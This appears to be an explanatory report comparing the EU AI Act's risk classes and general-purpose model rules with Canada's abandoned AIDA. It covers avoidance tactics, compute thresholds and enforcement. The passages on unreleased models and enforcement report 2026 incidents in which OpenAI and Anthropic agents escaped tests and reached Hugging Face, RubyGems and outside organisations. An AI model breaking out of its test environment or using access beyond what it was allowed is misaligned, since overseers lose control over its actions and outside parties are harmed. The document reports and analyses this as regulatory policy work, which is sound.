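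Ferrario proposes treating two systems as the same if they have the same function, the same requirements for working properly and the same overall level of performance against those requirements. This is clearer than anything in the Act, but someone has to combine accuracy, safety, fairness and other qualities into one level. Ferrario accepts that the weight given to each depends on the designer and the context, and wants providers to declare and justify their weights. Providers could still choose weights that make an awkward update look minor.

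### Three ways to avoid duties

An authority that finds a listed system in the wrong class can't easily tell whether the provider misread the Act or chose a convenient reading. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, study the second possibility. They look for conduct that obeys the letter of the Act, defeats its purpose and saves the firm money. They cite estimates that making a system compliant costs up to €400,000, so the savings could be considerable. The Act's highest fines reach €35 million or 7% of global revenue, which also gives firms a strong reason to comply with its letter.

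Yew and colleagues group the tactics by how much of the Act a firm would escape:

- **Scope.** The firm argues that the Act does not apply at all, because its product is not an AI system or has no link to the EU market. It might, for instance, put a simple rule-based program on top of an AI model and call the whole thing traditional software. Yew and colleagues compare this to seed producers who, once the EU regulated genetically modified crops, used radiation and chemicals to create similar plants that fell outside the definition.
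- **Exemptions.** The firm accepts that it has an AI system but claims one of the Act's exemptions, for scientific research or open-source release. The comparison here is with Japan, which killed about 330 whales a year under an exemption for research.
- **Categories.** The firm accepts that the Act applies but aims for a lighter class or a lighter role. For large models this can mean keeping training compute below a threshold. For role-shifting, Yew and colleagues point to EU data protection law, under which Microsoft argued that schools, and not Microsoft, had to answer students' requests for information about their data.

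The exemptions offer limited help to the provider of a listed system. The open-source exemption does not cover high-risk systems, so a company can't exempt a hiring tool from the Act by publishing its code. The research exemption is more useful because it doesn't clearly exclude commercial research. But it covers only systems developed and put into service solely for research, so a firm loses it when it sells the system. Yew and colleagues worry more about leakage, where a firm develops data or models under the exemption and lets them end up in its products without checking closely.

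### A token human reviewer

The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system with some autonomy. Yew and colleagues suggest that a firm could add a person who approves each output and then argue that the system runs partly "on humans" and has no real autonomy. If the argument worked, none of the Act would apply to the system, including the human oversight rules that might have made the reviewer useful. Applicants or patients would gain little from the review, since people tend to rely too much on a machine's advice and pass on its errors.

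The argument looks legally weak. The Act's definition lists recommendations among the outputs of an AI system, and a person normally decides whether to accept a recommendation.

The Commission's draft guidelines of 2026 block a similar move. As Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) quotes them, a provider can't get a system classed as low-risk "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". But the draft covers only high-risk classification, and the Commission leaves the definition of an AI system to separate guidelines. The draft therefore doesn't address the claim that a product isn't an AI system at all, or a variant in which staff outside the EU read the AI's output and send only their own decision to Europe. The Act's preamble says that the law should cover output intended for use in the EU, but Yew and colleagues think a firm could still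 argue that the output was a human's.

### An education tool sold as a general-purpose model

Software that grades students or decides on admissions is on the EU list of high-risk uses. Providers of general-purpose models have fewer duties than providers of high-risk systems, even if the model is classed as having systemic risk. Yew and colleagues therefore expect some firms to present an education product as a general-purpose model with many uses, including in schools, so that they can reach the same classrooms with fewer duties.

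If teachers log in to a product and upload essays, it has an interface and is a system, even if its marketing calls it a model. It could still avoid the list as a general-purpose system, but paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines, if the Commission adopts it, would prevent this for finished products marketed for almost any use.

It would not affect a company that really sells only a model. If that company supplies an education firm that builds a grading tool and sells it to schools, the education firm is the provider of a high-risk system. The Act is meant to divide the work this way, and the heavy duties still apply to the grading tool, but they fall on a firm that may know much less about the model than the company that supplied it.

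### A narrowly stated purpose

A provider can also describe its product as narrowly as possible. If a customer then puts the product to a listed use, the customer takes over the provider's duties. Yew and colleagues think this gives providers an incentive to be "unimaginative" about what customers might do. A narrow description leaves the provider with fewer uses to test for and makes it easier for customers to become legally responsible.

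The draft guidelines would stop a provider from avoiding the high-risk class by excluding recruitment only in its terms of service, but not a provider that excludes it consistently in all its materials. The test in paragraph 12 depends on how the provider presents the product, not on what the provider knows about actual use. A company whose usage data showed thousands of customers ranking job applicants could keep its product out of the high-risk class as long as its instructions, contracts and advertisements all ruled out that use.

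Paragraph 12 may make narrow descriptions more common. At present, a firm might hope to avoid the list by calling its product general. If a general description makes the product high-risk, the firm's easiest response is to exclude every listed use in writing and change nothing else. Customers would at least get a clear warning, but many would probably use the product as before.

Yew and colleagues suggest that a business customer might steer a high-risk system with written prompts instead of retraining the model, to avoid becoming the provider through a substantial modification. The customer could then deny having modified the system, even where the prompts have the same effect as retraining.

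The draft does more to prevent avoidance through system design. Slaughter and May's *A look at the Annex 1 and 3 EU AI Act guidelines* says the draft's rule on linked components and AI agents is meant to stop firms from designing systems to avoid the high-risk class. The draft also leaves little room for the "risk hacking" that Gasiola and colleagues describe, at least when a provider seeks an exception for a listed use. If only the four conditions count, a provider gains nothing at that stage from a low estimate of the probability of harm. It could still use such an estimate later, when it decides how much risk may remain in a high-risk system.

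### How much avoidance has happened

Yew and colleagues present their tactics as hypotheses and warn that courts may reject some of the arguments. Because they found little documented avoidance of the Act, they rely on examples involving seeds, whales and data protection. Two of their observations come closest to direct evidence. The first is that AI products described as general were already entering education, though a firm may have honest reasons for that. The second concerns lobbying over a future law rather than avoidance of an existing one. Workday, which sells recruitment software, was promoting policies that would cover AI only when it is a "controlling" factor in an important decision, and Yew and colleagues note that this might exclude Workday's own products.

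More recent work hasn't added much evidence. Gasiola and colleagues (2026) document no cases of risk hacking, and Ferrario's hospital and airport examples are illustrations. This is partly because the high-risk duties don't start until December 2027, so firms have had little to avoid. By contrast, researchers have already measured how employers in New York City responded to a law on hiring software.

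Some kinds of avoidance will also be hard to document later. Claims to the four exceptions appear in the EU database, but a provider that says its product is not an AI system, or that its purpose is not on the list, registers nothing. Yew and colleagues would like independent assessors to check classifications, but an assessor would first need to know that the product exists.

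## The EU rules for large general-purpose models

Under the AI Act, a company that supplies a language model to the maker of a grading tool has duties of its own. The European Commission did not originally plan this part of the Act. Its draft of April 2021 classified AI systems by their intended use, and it had no class for language models, which have no particular use until somebody builds a product on them or types a request. The draft would have placed heavy duties on the maker of the grading tool but none on the developer of the model inside it.

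The Council was already adding rules for general-purpose systems when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the Parliament added its own version in 2023. The final Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose models, and the duties in it took effect on 2 August 2025.

Regulating the model makes sense because its faults carry over into the products built on it. In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) give the example of a leading language model whose biased output could distort hiring, lending and content moderation at once. Each business that used the model would see only its own part of the problem, and few could retrain the model.

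### Two sets of duties

Under Article 3(63), a general-purpose model shows "significant generality", performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently and can become part of many products. Because this definition is vague, the Commission added a rule of thumb in its July 2025 guidelines. A model probably qualifies if it was trained using more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Models that play chess or predict the weather don't qualify.

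All providers of general-purpose models have some duties, which the law firm Steptoe lists in *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable*. Providers of models with systemic risk have further duties under Article 55.

| Class | Main test | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model | More than 10^23 FLOP and able to generate language | Technical documentation, a public summary of the training content, a copyright policy |
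| General-purpose model with systemic risk | High-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes above 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the Commission | All of the above, plus testing the model, assessing and reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents, and cybersecurity |

A provider that publishes its model under an open-source licence is exempt from some of the documentation duties, unless the model has systemic risk.

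### How a model enters the heavier class

According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a general-purpose model belongs in the heavier class if it has "high impact capabilities". Article 3(64) defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Commission may use benchmarks and other technical tools to check for them, but Article 51 names no benchmark and sets no pass mark. The Act does presume that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total.

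The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting this condition, or of learning that it will, according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page. Developers plan their computing budgets in advance, so the duty to notify can begin before the model exists.

A provider can use its notification to contest the presumption. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), it has to show from the model's capabilities that the model poses no systemic risk. Hacker and colleagues favor a more generous reading of the law, in which high-impact capabilities are necessary but not sufficient for the heavier class, so a very capable model with near-perfect safeguards might stay out of it. The guidelines leave little room for that argument, because safeguards don't change what the underlying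 model can do.

The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the line, if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. It may act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. The panel needs only a simple majority to issue an alert, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The Commission must then weigh the criteria in Annex XIII, whose text is available on Prighter's *Annex XIII* page:

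- the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), the size or quality of the training data, and the training compute
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- results on benchmarks, including how autonomous the model is and what tools it can use
- its reach, which the Act presumes to be high once 10,000 registered businesses in the EU have access, and the number of registered end users

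Designation therefore combines several tests that other laws use separately. A model could qualify partly because many people depend on it, even if its training was cheap. The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new evidence.

### The risks in the Code of Practice

Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks but does not list them. Independent experts listed them in a Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary, and providers that follow it can use it to show that they comply with the Act.

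The Code names four systemic risks that signatories must always consider:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop a model
- cyber offence, meaning help with attacks on computer systems
- harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour

Signatories must also look for other risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Hacker and colleagues doubt that this wider search will have much effect in practice. They would have preferred the list of named risks to include large-scale discrimination and false information, since both can damage institutions.

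Hacker and colleagues trace part of the problem to the Act's definition of a systemic risk as one "specific to" high-impact capabilities. They think the reading most likely to prevail is that a risk qualifies only if it is significantly greater in the most advanced models than in older ones. Suppose an old image model and a new one are equally good at producing fake nude pictures of real people. The harm could be enormous, but it would not count as systemic risk under this reading, because the newer model does not increase it. Hacker and colleagues point out that image models well behind the frontier have been used for this.

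Under this definition, an older model may also lose its high-impact status once better models appear and it is no longer among the most advanced, even if the same people still use it for the same purposes. Hacker and colleagues prefer the approach of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Its heavier duties depend on having 45 million monthly users, so a platform's class doesn't change when a competitor develops better technology.

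They accept that legislators may have good reasons to put the heavy duties on only a few models, such as sparing small firms or focusing on the most likely sources of danger. But they object that the Act turns this policy choice into a definition, which implies that smaller models can't pose systemic risks.

### Estimating training compute

Engineers usually estimate the training compute of a language model with a short formula:

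Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a piece of text, often part of a word. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make a prediction. Working out how to correct the error takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six.

With 15 trillion tokens of training text, the results for two models of different sizes are:

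- 70 billion parameters: 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, below the line.
- 400 billion parameters: 6 × (400 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, above the line.

A model trained on 15 trillion tokens crosses 10^25 FLOP at about 111 billion parameters. A developer could stay just under that threshold by choosing 110 billion, and hardly anyone could tell the resulting model from one with 112 billion. A model with 70 billion parameters would also cross the threshold if its developer trained it on about 24 trillion tokens.

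Many developers have adopted an efficient design in which a model uses only some of its parameters for each token. For these models, only the parameters used per token go into the formula. A model that has 600 billion parameters but uses 40 billion per token therefore comes to 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is less than the 70-billion-parameter model.

Besides the first long training run, the total should also include the computation used to generate artificial training data and to fine-tune the model before release. *Recital 111*, a part of the Act's preamble reproduced on the European Commission's website, includes both.

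### Capability without the training compute

Developers have several ways to build a capable model with less training compute than the EU threshold. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews the research on these methods and concludes that training compute no longer determines capability among the most advanced models.

In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the output of a large one. The small model can gain much of the large one's ability with a fraction of the computation used to train the large one. The guidelines partly cover companies that distil their own models. According to Technology's Legal Edge, a smaller variant still counts as a general-purpose model if the larger one it came from did, but this keeps it only in the lighter class. The recital counts the computation spent on generating artificial data but does not mention the computation used to train the model that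 generated it. A firm that distils another company's model may not know that second figure.

A developer can fine-tune an existing model, reuse some of its components or enlarge it. The new training may be a small part of the total, so counting only that part can leave out most of the training behind the model. Including all the earlier training would solve this in theory, but a developer that builds on another company's model depends on that company's figures, which may not be published.

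**Computation at the time of use.** A trained model can also do better if it reasons for longer or makes many attempts, neither of which changes its training compute. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem 5% of the time, and a computer can check the answers. In 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one correct answer is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%. Ansari suggests that an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one go might take only 10^24 in a model that uses more computation to answer. Computation during use is also how o1-mini, the small OpenAI model of 2024, could outperform much larger ones. Access to tools and a lasting memory can add to the effect.

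Most developers use these methods because they save money or improve results. A regulator that finds a strong model just below 10^25 FLOP therefore can't infer that its developer was avoiding the Act, though the motive makes no difference to the people exposed to the model.

The 10^25 FLOP threshold can also cover too many models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that the training compute of frontier models doubles about every six months. At that rate it grows tenfold in about 20 months, so a fixed threshold would come to include models far behind the frontier. The same paper reports a proposal by Erben and colleagues to raise the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, a figure that several other laws and bills already use, and to review it regularly.

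Raising the threshold would exempt the 400-billion-parameter model in the example above, but it would also make it easier to keep a dangerous model below the threshold through distillation or longer reasoning. Growing computing budgets are a reason to raise the threshold and better methods are a reason to lower it, so no single number can account for both.

### The defence of a compute threshold

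The main argument for the threshold is that a developer can apply it before training with simple arithmetic, while tests based on a model's abilities or users can only be applied later. A small firm whose model is a hundred times below the threshold can tell that the presumption won't apply to it.

Ansari's paper on hardware summarizes other researchers' arguments for using compute as a basis for regulation. Large training runs need buildings and electricity that outsiders can detect, governments can restrict access to advanced chips, and operations can be counted. Data and algorithms are much harder to detect, restrict or count. But regulators get their compute figures from developers, and Ansari finds that no jurisdiction has an independent technical way to verify them.

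The EU's version also provides a way to correct each kind of error. A provider with a harmless model above the threshold can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate a dangerous model below it. Recital 111 presents designation as a complement to the threshold for this reason. These corrections make the threshold easier to defend than a cut-off with no exceptions.

The two corrections are unlikely to work equally well, though. A provider whose model is caught unnecessarily by the threshold knows that model and has every reason to complain. The provider of a missed model may know just as much but has a strong incentive to keep quiet, so the Commission or its panel must find the model, gather enough evidence and make a case that can survive in court. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Commission's evaluation unit had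 36 staff just before the Commission's enforcement powers began.

### Whether the Commission could designate ESM3

ESM3 is a family of protein-design models made by EvolutionaryScale. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest. This can help with vaccines and treatments, but it might also help someone make a biological weapon. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) argue that ESM3's provider should have the duties in Article 55.

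They divide a biological attack into seven steps and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. They based these ratings on the model's documentation, did not test them in experiments, and call them subjective. Other researchers they cite think today's biological tools are unlikely to add much to the real danger. An attacker with a good design would still need materials and a laboratory, and would have to avoid being caught.

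Even if the danger is as great as Qureshi and colleagues fear, the law makes it difficult to designate ESM3. They estimate its training compute at about 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the amount that triggers the presumption. Annex XIII's mention of biological sequences as a kind of input and output favors designation, but the Commission can designate only a *general-purpose* model, and ESM3's many tasks all involve proteins.

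The Act doesn't settle whether a model that performs many tasks within one field counts as general-purpose. Its preamble suggests that a model with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data should count, which favours including ESM3. The Commission's guidelines favour excluding it, because ESM3 does not generate human language and the guidelines exclude models trained specifically to model physical systems. Designation is meant to cover models that the compute threshold misses, but another proxy, the ability to generate language, can rule out a model like ESM3 before designation is considered.

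Qureshi and colleagues suggest that the Commission read "generality" more broadly, designate ESM3 and then revise the guidelines. Since the guidelines aren't binding, it could do this without new legislation. A more durable remedy would be to amend Article 51 so that the Commission could designate any model that meets the criteria in Annex XIII, whether or not it is general-purpose. That would take years and give the Commission power over a much wider range of scientific software.

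The paper makes a mistake about ESM3's compute that affects its argument. It attributes 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP to the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters, and gives the training data as 771 billion tokens. By the usual formula, one pass through that data would take the smallest version only about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP, so it would need about 165 passes to reach the stated figure. The largest version, with 98 billion parameters, would need between two and three, so the figure almost certainly belongs to that version.

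The smallest version then falls well short of even the 10^23 FLOP in the guidelines, although Qureshi and colleagues thought it was ten times above that figure. Yet it is the version that anyone can download and run. EvolutionaryScale offers the larger versions only through its online service, with safety filters. In this family of models, regulators using a compute test would pay most attention to the version the company controls most. The objection to the language criterion still holds for all of them.

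### Models that never leave the company

OpenAI had GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it, and a developer may decide never to release a model. Employees can use an unreleased model to write software or carry out research, and the model may have internet access. Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies to unreleased models.

The argument against starts from Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development on a model before its provider places it on the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* finds the same exclusion in the definition of a general-purpose model. In an interview in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, calls the Act "product legislation". Its central ideas are placing something on the market and putting it into service, and neither has happened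 to a model in a developer's test environment.

The Commission takes the opposite view. It told Soares that the duties for the most advanced models apply "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". The notification rule gives this some support, since a provider may have to notify the Commission before it has a model to sell. The preamble also supports it, because it exempts purely internal use from counting as placing a model on the market only when that use isn't essential to a product or service for others and doesn't affect people's rights. It adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, therefore warns companies not to assume that a model kept in-house is outside the Act.

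Whether the exemption applies may depend largely on how the company uses the model. If hundreds of engineers use it every day to write code for a product on sale in Europe, "research" doesn't describe that work well, and the model may well be essential to the product. The exemption fits much better if a few researchers are testing the model in an isolated environment.

The incidents that started the dispute were of the second kind. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. The exemption in Article 2(8) doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", but an accidental escape fits that term poorly, even though these agents reached the real world. The Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory, which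 suggests that the trial must be intended to take place there.

If the critics are right, a model's class depends on its developer's decision to release it as well as on its compute. Two companies could each train a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP. A company that released its model would have all the duties in Article 55, while a company still testing its model might have none, even if that model was more dangerous and had already broken into someone else's computers. MLex (2026) reported in September that lawmakers were among those asking whether the EU should change the law.

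### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. It can test models, restrict their availability in the EU and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A further regulation, in force since 10 August, governs how the Commission carries out evaluations and proceedings that may lead to a fine.

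So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. Its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, sent the first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Mätzler represents such providers before the regulator and describes the Office's approach up to August as very cooperative.

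The Commission's tone became sharper after the escapes. On 11 September a spokesman said that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). On 9 October the scientific panel held a special meeting about loss-of-control incidents. Five days later, Euronews reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *AI must remain under human direction*). The questions cover security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

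Soares describes another case that may test the law sooner. In May 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. The Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI didn't file the report the Act requires. But OpenAI had to file it only if the Act applied to the model during the test, which is the point in dispute.

As of early December 2026, the Commission doesn't appear to have fined a provider or recalled a model under these rules. It also doesn't appear to have designated any model below the threshold, or to have published the list of models with systemic risk that Article 52 requires it to keep. ChatGPT was designated under the Digital Services Act on 31 August (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*), but that designation concerned the chat service, not the models behind it.

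The July amendments left the threshold at 10^25 FLOP, and the European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act* page describes it as "currently under review". The Commission can change the number by delegated act, without another amendment to the law.

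## Canada's abandoned rules for high-impact systems

In June 2022, the Canadian government tried to regulate AI by impact when it introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) as the third part of Bill C-27, a larger bill mostly about privacy. AIDA put its main duties on the people and organizations responsible for "high-impact systems". They would have had to assess and reduce the risks of harm and biased output, monitor the results, publish a plain-language description of the system, and tell the minister if it caused material harm.

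The bill defined a high-impact system as one that met criteria set out in regulations, which the government had not yet written. The technology lawyer Barry Sookman (2023), in *Government proposals to amend AIDA*, objected that this took away a decision that belonged to Parliament. Fekete, Ip and Kardash (2023), three lawyers at the firm Osler, found in *Key features and implications of ISED's sweeping amendments* that the missing regulations made it hard to judge whether the law would work.

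### The factors in the companion document

In March 2023 the government published a companion document with the main factors it would consider when it wrote the criteria:

- evidence of risks to health, safety or human rights, from the intended purpose or from unintended consequences
- the severity of the possible harm
- the scale of use
- harm that had already happened
- whether people could realistically opt out of the system
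- the age of the people affected, and imbalances in their economic or social circumstances
- how well other laws already covered the risks

These factors come close to an impact test. The invented water plant controller would have been a strong candidate for the high-impact class, since its failure could harm 10,000 people and residents can't choose another water supply. But the document gave the factors no weights and set no threshold, so a company could not have worked out the class of a mildly annoying system with millions of users, or of a dangerous system that another law partly covered. The document also had no legal force. The government expected to need at least two years after the bill passed to write the regulations and bring them into effect.

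### Seven listed uses

On 28 November 2023 the industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, sent a parliamentary committee the text of his amendments. He wrote that stakeholders and members of Parliament had asked most consistently for more clarity. Under the new definition, a system was high-impact if at least one of its intended uses "may reasonably be concluded to fall within a class of uses" in a schedule to the Act. The schedule listed seven classes, and the minister's department, ISED, gave reasons for each.

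| Listed use | Main reason |
|---|---|
| Decisions about employment, from recruitment to termination | A long history of discrimination, which AI can learn from old data |
| Whether to provide services to a person, which kind, at what cost and in what order | Discrimination such as refusing services to certain neighbourhoods |
| Biometric information used to identify people or assess their behaviour or state of mind | Privacy, errors linked to race and gender, psychological harm |
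| Moderating or ranking content on online platforms | Influence on what people see and can express |
| Health care and emergency services, except medical devices | Health and safety, discrimination in triage |
| Decisions by courts and administrative bodies about a party to a case | People's freedom and access to justice |
| Helping police and other peace officers in their duties | The power of police over people's rights |

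The amendments replaced an impact test with a list of uses. A system's class would have depended on its purpose, regardless of how much harm it could do. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank, described Bill C-27 as proposing a "broad, impact-based regime". After the amendments, that description fitted the term "high-impact" better than it fitted the test for classifying systems.

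Impact remained relevant only when the federal cabinet added, changed or deleted classes on the list, which it could do by regulation. The cabinet then had to consider the risk of adverse impacts on individuals, society and the economy, how severe and widespread those impacts were, the circumstances of the people affected, and whether another law already regulated the use adequately. Most of these factors came from the companion document, but the cabinet no longer had to consider whether people could opt out or whether harm had already happened.

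Sookman (2023), in *Analyzing AIDA 2.0*, pointed out that the cabinet would have had to consider these factors but not satisfy them. It could therefore have listed a use that another law already regulated well. The factors also didn't limit the original seven classes, which would have become law without anyone having to show that they fit the factors.

The list contained no class for critical infrastructure, so the law would not have covered the water plant controller, though it might have covered a program that set the price of a streaming subscription. According to Sookman, the companion document had mentioned autonomous driving, but none of the seven classes covered that either. The cabinet could have added classes for both later.

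Whether a list of regulated AI systems covers a health tool depends on how the list fits with other laws. Under the EU's AI Act, a health tool may avoid the high-risk duties because it is not a medical device. Canada's AIDA would have done the reverse, covering other health tools but leaving medical devices to Health Canada, which already checks them before sale. Among the tools AIDA would have covered, ISED specifically mentioned systems that give people health advice over the internet.

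The amended bill would have applied only to systems in international or interprovincial trade. It would not have regulated the government's own use of AI, for which federal departments have a separate directive with a scoring questionnaire. But a private firm that sold a high-impact system to a court or police force would have had to comply.

### Hiring software in Canada and the EU

Canada's first class largely overlapped with the EU's employment area. Both covered recruitment, promotion and termination, so a tool that ranks job applicants would fall under either. The EU's list also names monitoring workers' performance and assigning tasks based on their behaviour. The Canadian class didn't name these, but its examples were not exhaustive.

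The two laws would have differed in how they treated a tool that finds duplicate CVs. In the EU, its provider can claim the exception for narrow procedural tasks, as long as the tool doesn't profile anyone. The Canadian schedule had no such exceptions and covered any use "in matters relating to determinations in respect of employment". Removing duplicate applications plausibly relates to deciding whom to hire.

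ISED answered that the duties would grow with the risk. A low-risk use within a class would need "correspondingly minimal mitigation effort". The EU considers whether a task is minor when it classifies a system, while Canada would have considered this only when setting the provider's duties. A provider could not have kept its ranking tool out of the class by describing it as preparatory work, because the class would have included preparatory work too.

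It can also burden companies whose systems pose little risk. The maker of the duplicate finder might have had almost nothing to mitigate, but it would still have had to assess possible adverse impacts, test its safeguards, write a manual, keep records and maintain a written accountability framework. The amendments allowed regulations to treat categories of systems differently, so the government could have lightened these duties for some systems. Until it did, a small software company would have had to guess how much compliance would cost.

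Canada's rules would also have let a new AI and Data Commissioner order a firm to hand over its assessment of whether a system was high-impact. The Commissioner would then have had to tell the firm in writing, with reasons, whether they agreed. But firms would not have had to register their conclusions, so the Commissioner would first have had to identify which firms to ask.

### Harm to individuals and harm to society

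AIDA defined harm as physical or psychological harm, property damage or economic loss suffered by an individual. It defined biased output as output that, directly or indirectly and without justification, treated an individual adversely on a ground in the Canadian Human Rights Act, such as race, sex or disability. A lender's program that treated people from poor neighbourhoods worse would produce biased output only if neighbourhood or income was a proxy for one of those grounds.

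Some large-scale harms fit these definitions. If a faulty program overcharges a million customers, each of them loses money. But if large numbers of AI-generated articles mislead voters before a referendum, they may change the result without any voter losing health, property or money. Damage to a public forest or a company's computers would also have fallen outside the definition unless individuals suffered as a result. OpenMedia, a Canadian digital rights group, reported that the Assembly of First Nations was concerned about data sovereignty, meaning a nation's control over data about its people. A nation can lose that control without any member suffering a loss that AIDA covered.

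ISED listed the moderation and ranking of online content as high-impact because of its "broad and cumulative" effects on society. Providers of high-impact systems would have had to assess "adverse impacts", a term that the minister's amendments did not define and that could include such effects. But they would have had to mitigate only the risks of harm or biased output, and the amendments did not change the definition of harm. A platform that concluded its ranking of posts was damaging public debate would have had no clear duty to change it unless it also found harm to individuals.

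By contrast, the definition set no minimum severity for harm to individuals. Sookman complained that the slightest psychological harm, perhaps even hurt feelings, or any economic loss would meet it.

The bill set a higher bar for its strongest duty, which depended on realised impact. If a high-impact system had caused serious harm, such as death or bodily injury, or its safeguards had proved ineffective against such harm, its operator had to shut it down until better safeguards were in place and report to the Commissioner. ISED wanted the duty to cover near misses, in which people escaped serious harm only through luck or outside intervention.

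### Duties for every general-purpose system

The 2022 bill had no separate rules for general-purpose systems. The amendments defined such a system as one designed for use, or for adaptation, in many fields and for many purposes, including some that its developers had not thought of. Before releasing one, a company had to:

- establish measures on the data used to develop it
- assess the adverse impacts of any reasonably foreseeable use
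- reduce the risks of harm and biased output, and test whether the safeguards worked
- build in features for human oversight
- describe its abilities, limits and risks in plain language
- make its best efforts to let the public recognise text, images, audio and video as AI-generated
- have a qualified third party assess its compliance

Whoever ran a general-purpose system after its release had to keep monitoring it and stop it after serious harm, as with a high-impact system. ISED reasoned that users of these systems try things nobody has anticipated, so a single assessment before release is not enough.

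This class had no threshold for training compute, number of users or ability. A start-up with a small language model would have had the same duties as OpenAI, although under the amendments the Commissioner would have had to consider a firm's size when enforcing them. The EU requires testing and incident reporting only for models with systemic risk. Canada's broader class would have burdened many harmless systems, but a developer could not have escaped it by distilling a large model into a smaller one or by letting a model reason for longer.

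The amendments required a third-party assessment for every general-purpose system but not for high-impact systems. An assistant that suggested recipes and travel plans would have needed an outside assessment, while a program that courts used to estimate who was likely to reoffend would not, unless regulations added that requirement. Cohere, a Toronto company that develops language models for businesses, argued in its *Submission to the Committee for Study of AIDA* (2024) that these assessments are expensive and that few experts can carry them out. It wanted them only for systems that pose a significant risk.

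The Canadian Chamber of Commerce (2024) opposed separate duties for general-purpose systems unless those duties were limited to the riskiest uses. It argued that a developer can't know whether a customer is using its language model for customer service or marketing, and that the customer is in a better position to manage the risks. This argument is fair for risks specific to one use, but weaker for a fault that carries over into every product built on the model.

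### Objections to the seven classes

The critics from business agreed with each other, but they were not entirely independent, so their agreement carries less weight than three separate readings would. The Chamber's brief repeats a sentence from Sookman's article almost word for word. The Chamber and Cohere, writing on the same day, also used nearly the same sentence to argue that Canada's list was "materially broader" than the EU's.

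Many of the critics' examples are still convincing. The Chamber noted that "services" could include home maintenance and entertainment as well as legal advice. It also thought the reference to assessing "behaviour" from biometric information might cover a headset that tracks a player's hands, or a camera that copies a person's mouth movements onto an avatar. Sookman quoted the law professor Teresa Scassa, who found the class on courts confusing because it identified a context, rather than the tools used there, as high-impact.

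The Chamber and Sookman both objected to the class on online content, which the EU's AI Act does not treat as high-risk. The EU regulates large platforms under the Digital Services Act instead. Sookman considered misinformation on platforms one of the greatest risks to democracy, and therefore wanted Parliament to address it in a separate law that also protected free speech.

The comparison with the EU holds for services, online content and minor employment tools, but not for critical infrastructure, which only the EU listed. The EU also lists education as a separate area. Canada would have had to use its class for services to cover school admission decisions, and perhaps could not have covered grading at all.

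Cohere mainly objected that a company would have all the duties even if its activities posed no material risk of harm. For example, it said any AI used in any part of employment would be high-impact, even if a person made the final decision. It proposed limiting the class to systems that pose a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The Canadian Bankers Association also asked for risk thresholds within each class.

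A risk threshold would have exempted the duplicate finder, but each provider would have had to judge whether its own risk was "significant", which would have brought back the uncertainty the list was meant to end. The Chamber's requests for a materiality threshold and greater certainty were therefore in tension.

The Chamber's narrower proposals also had problems. It wanted the employment class to cover only decisions that no human reviews, so an employer could have kept its software out of the class by having a manager approve the software's ranking. It wanted the services class to cover only government services, which would have excluded private lenders and insurers, even though its own suggested definition of high impact included credit and insurance.

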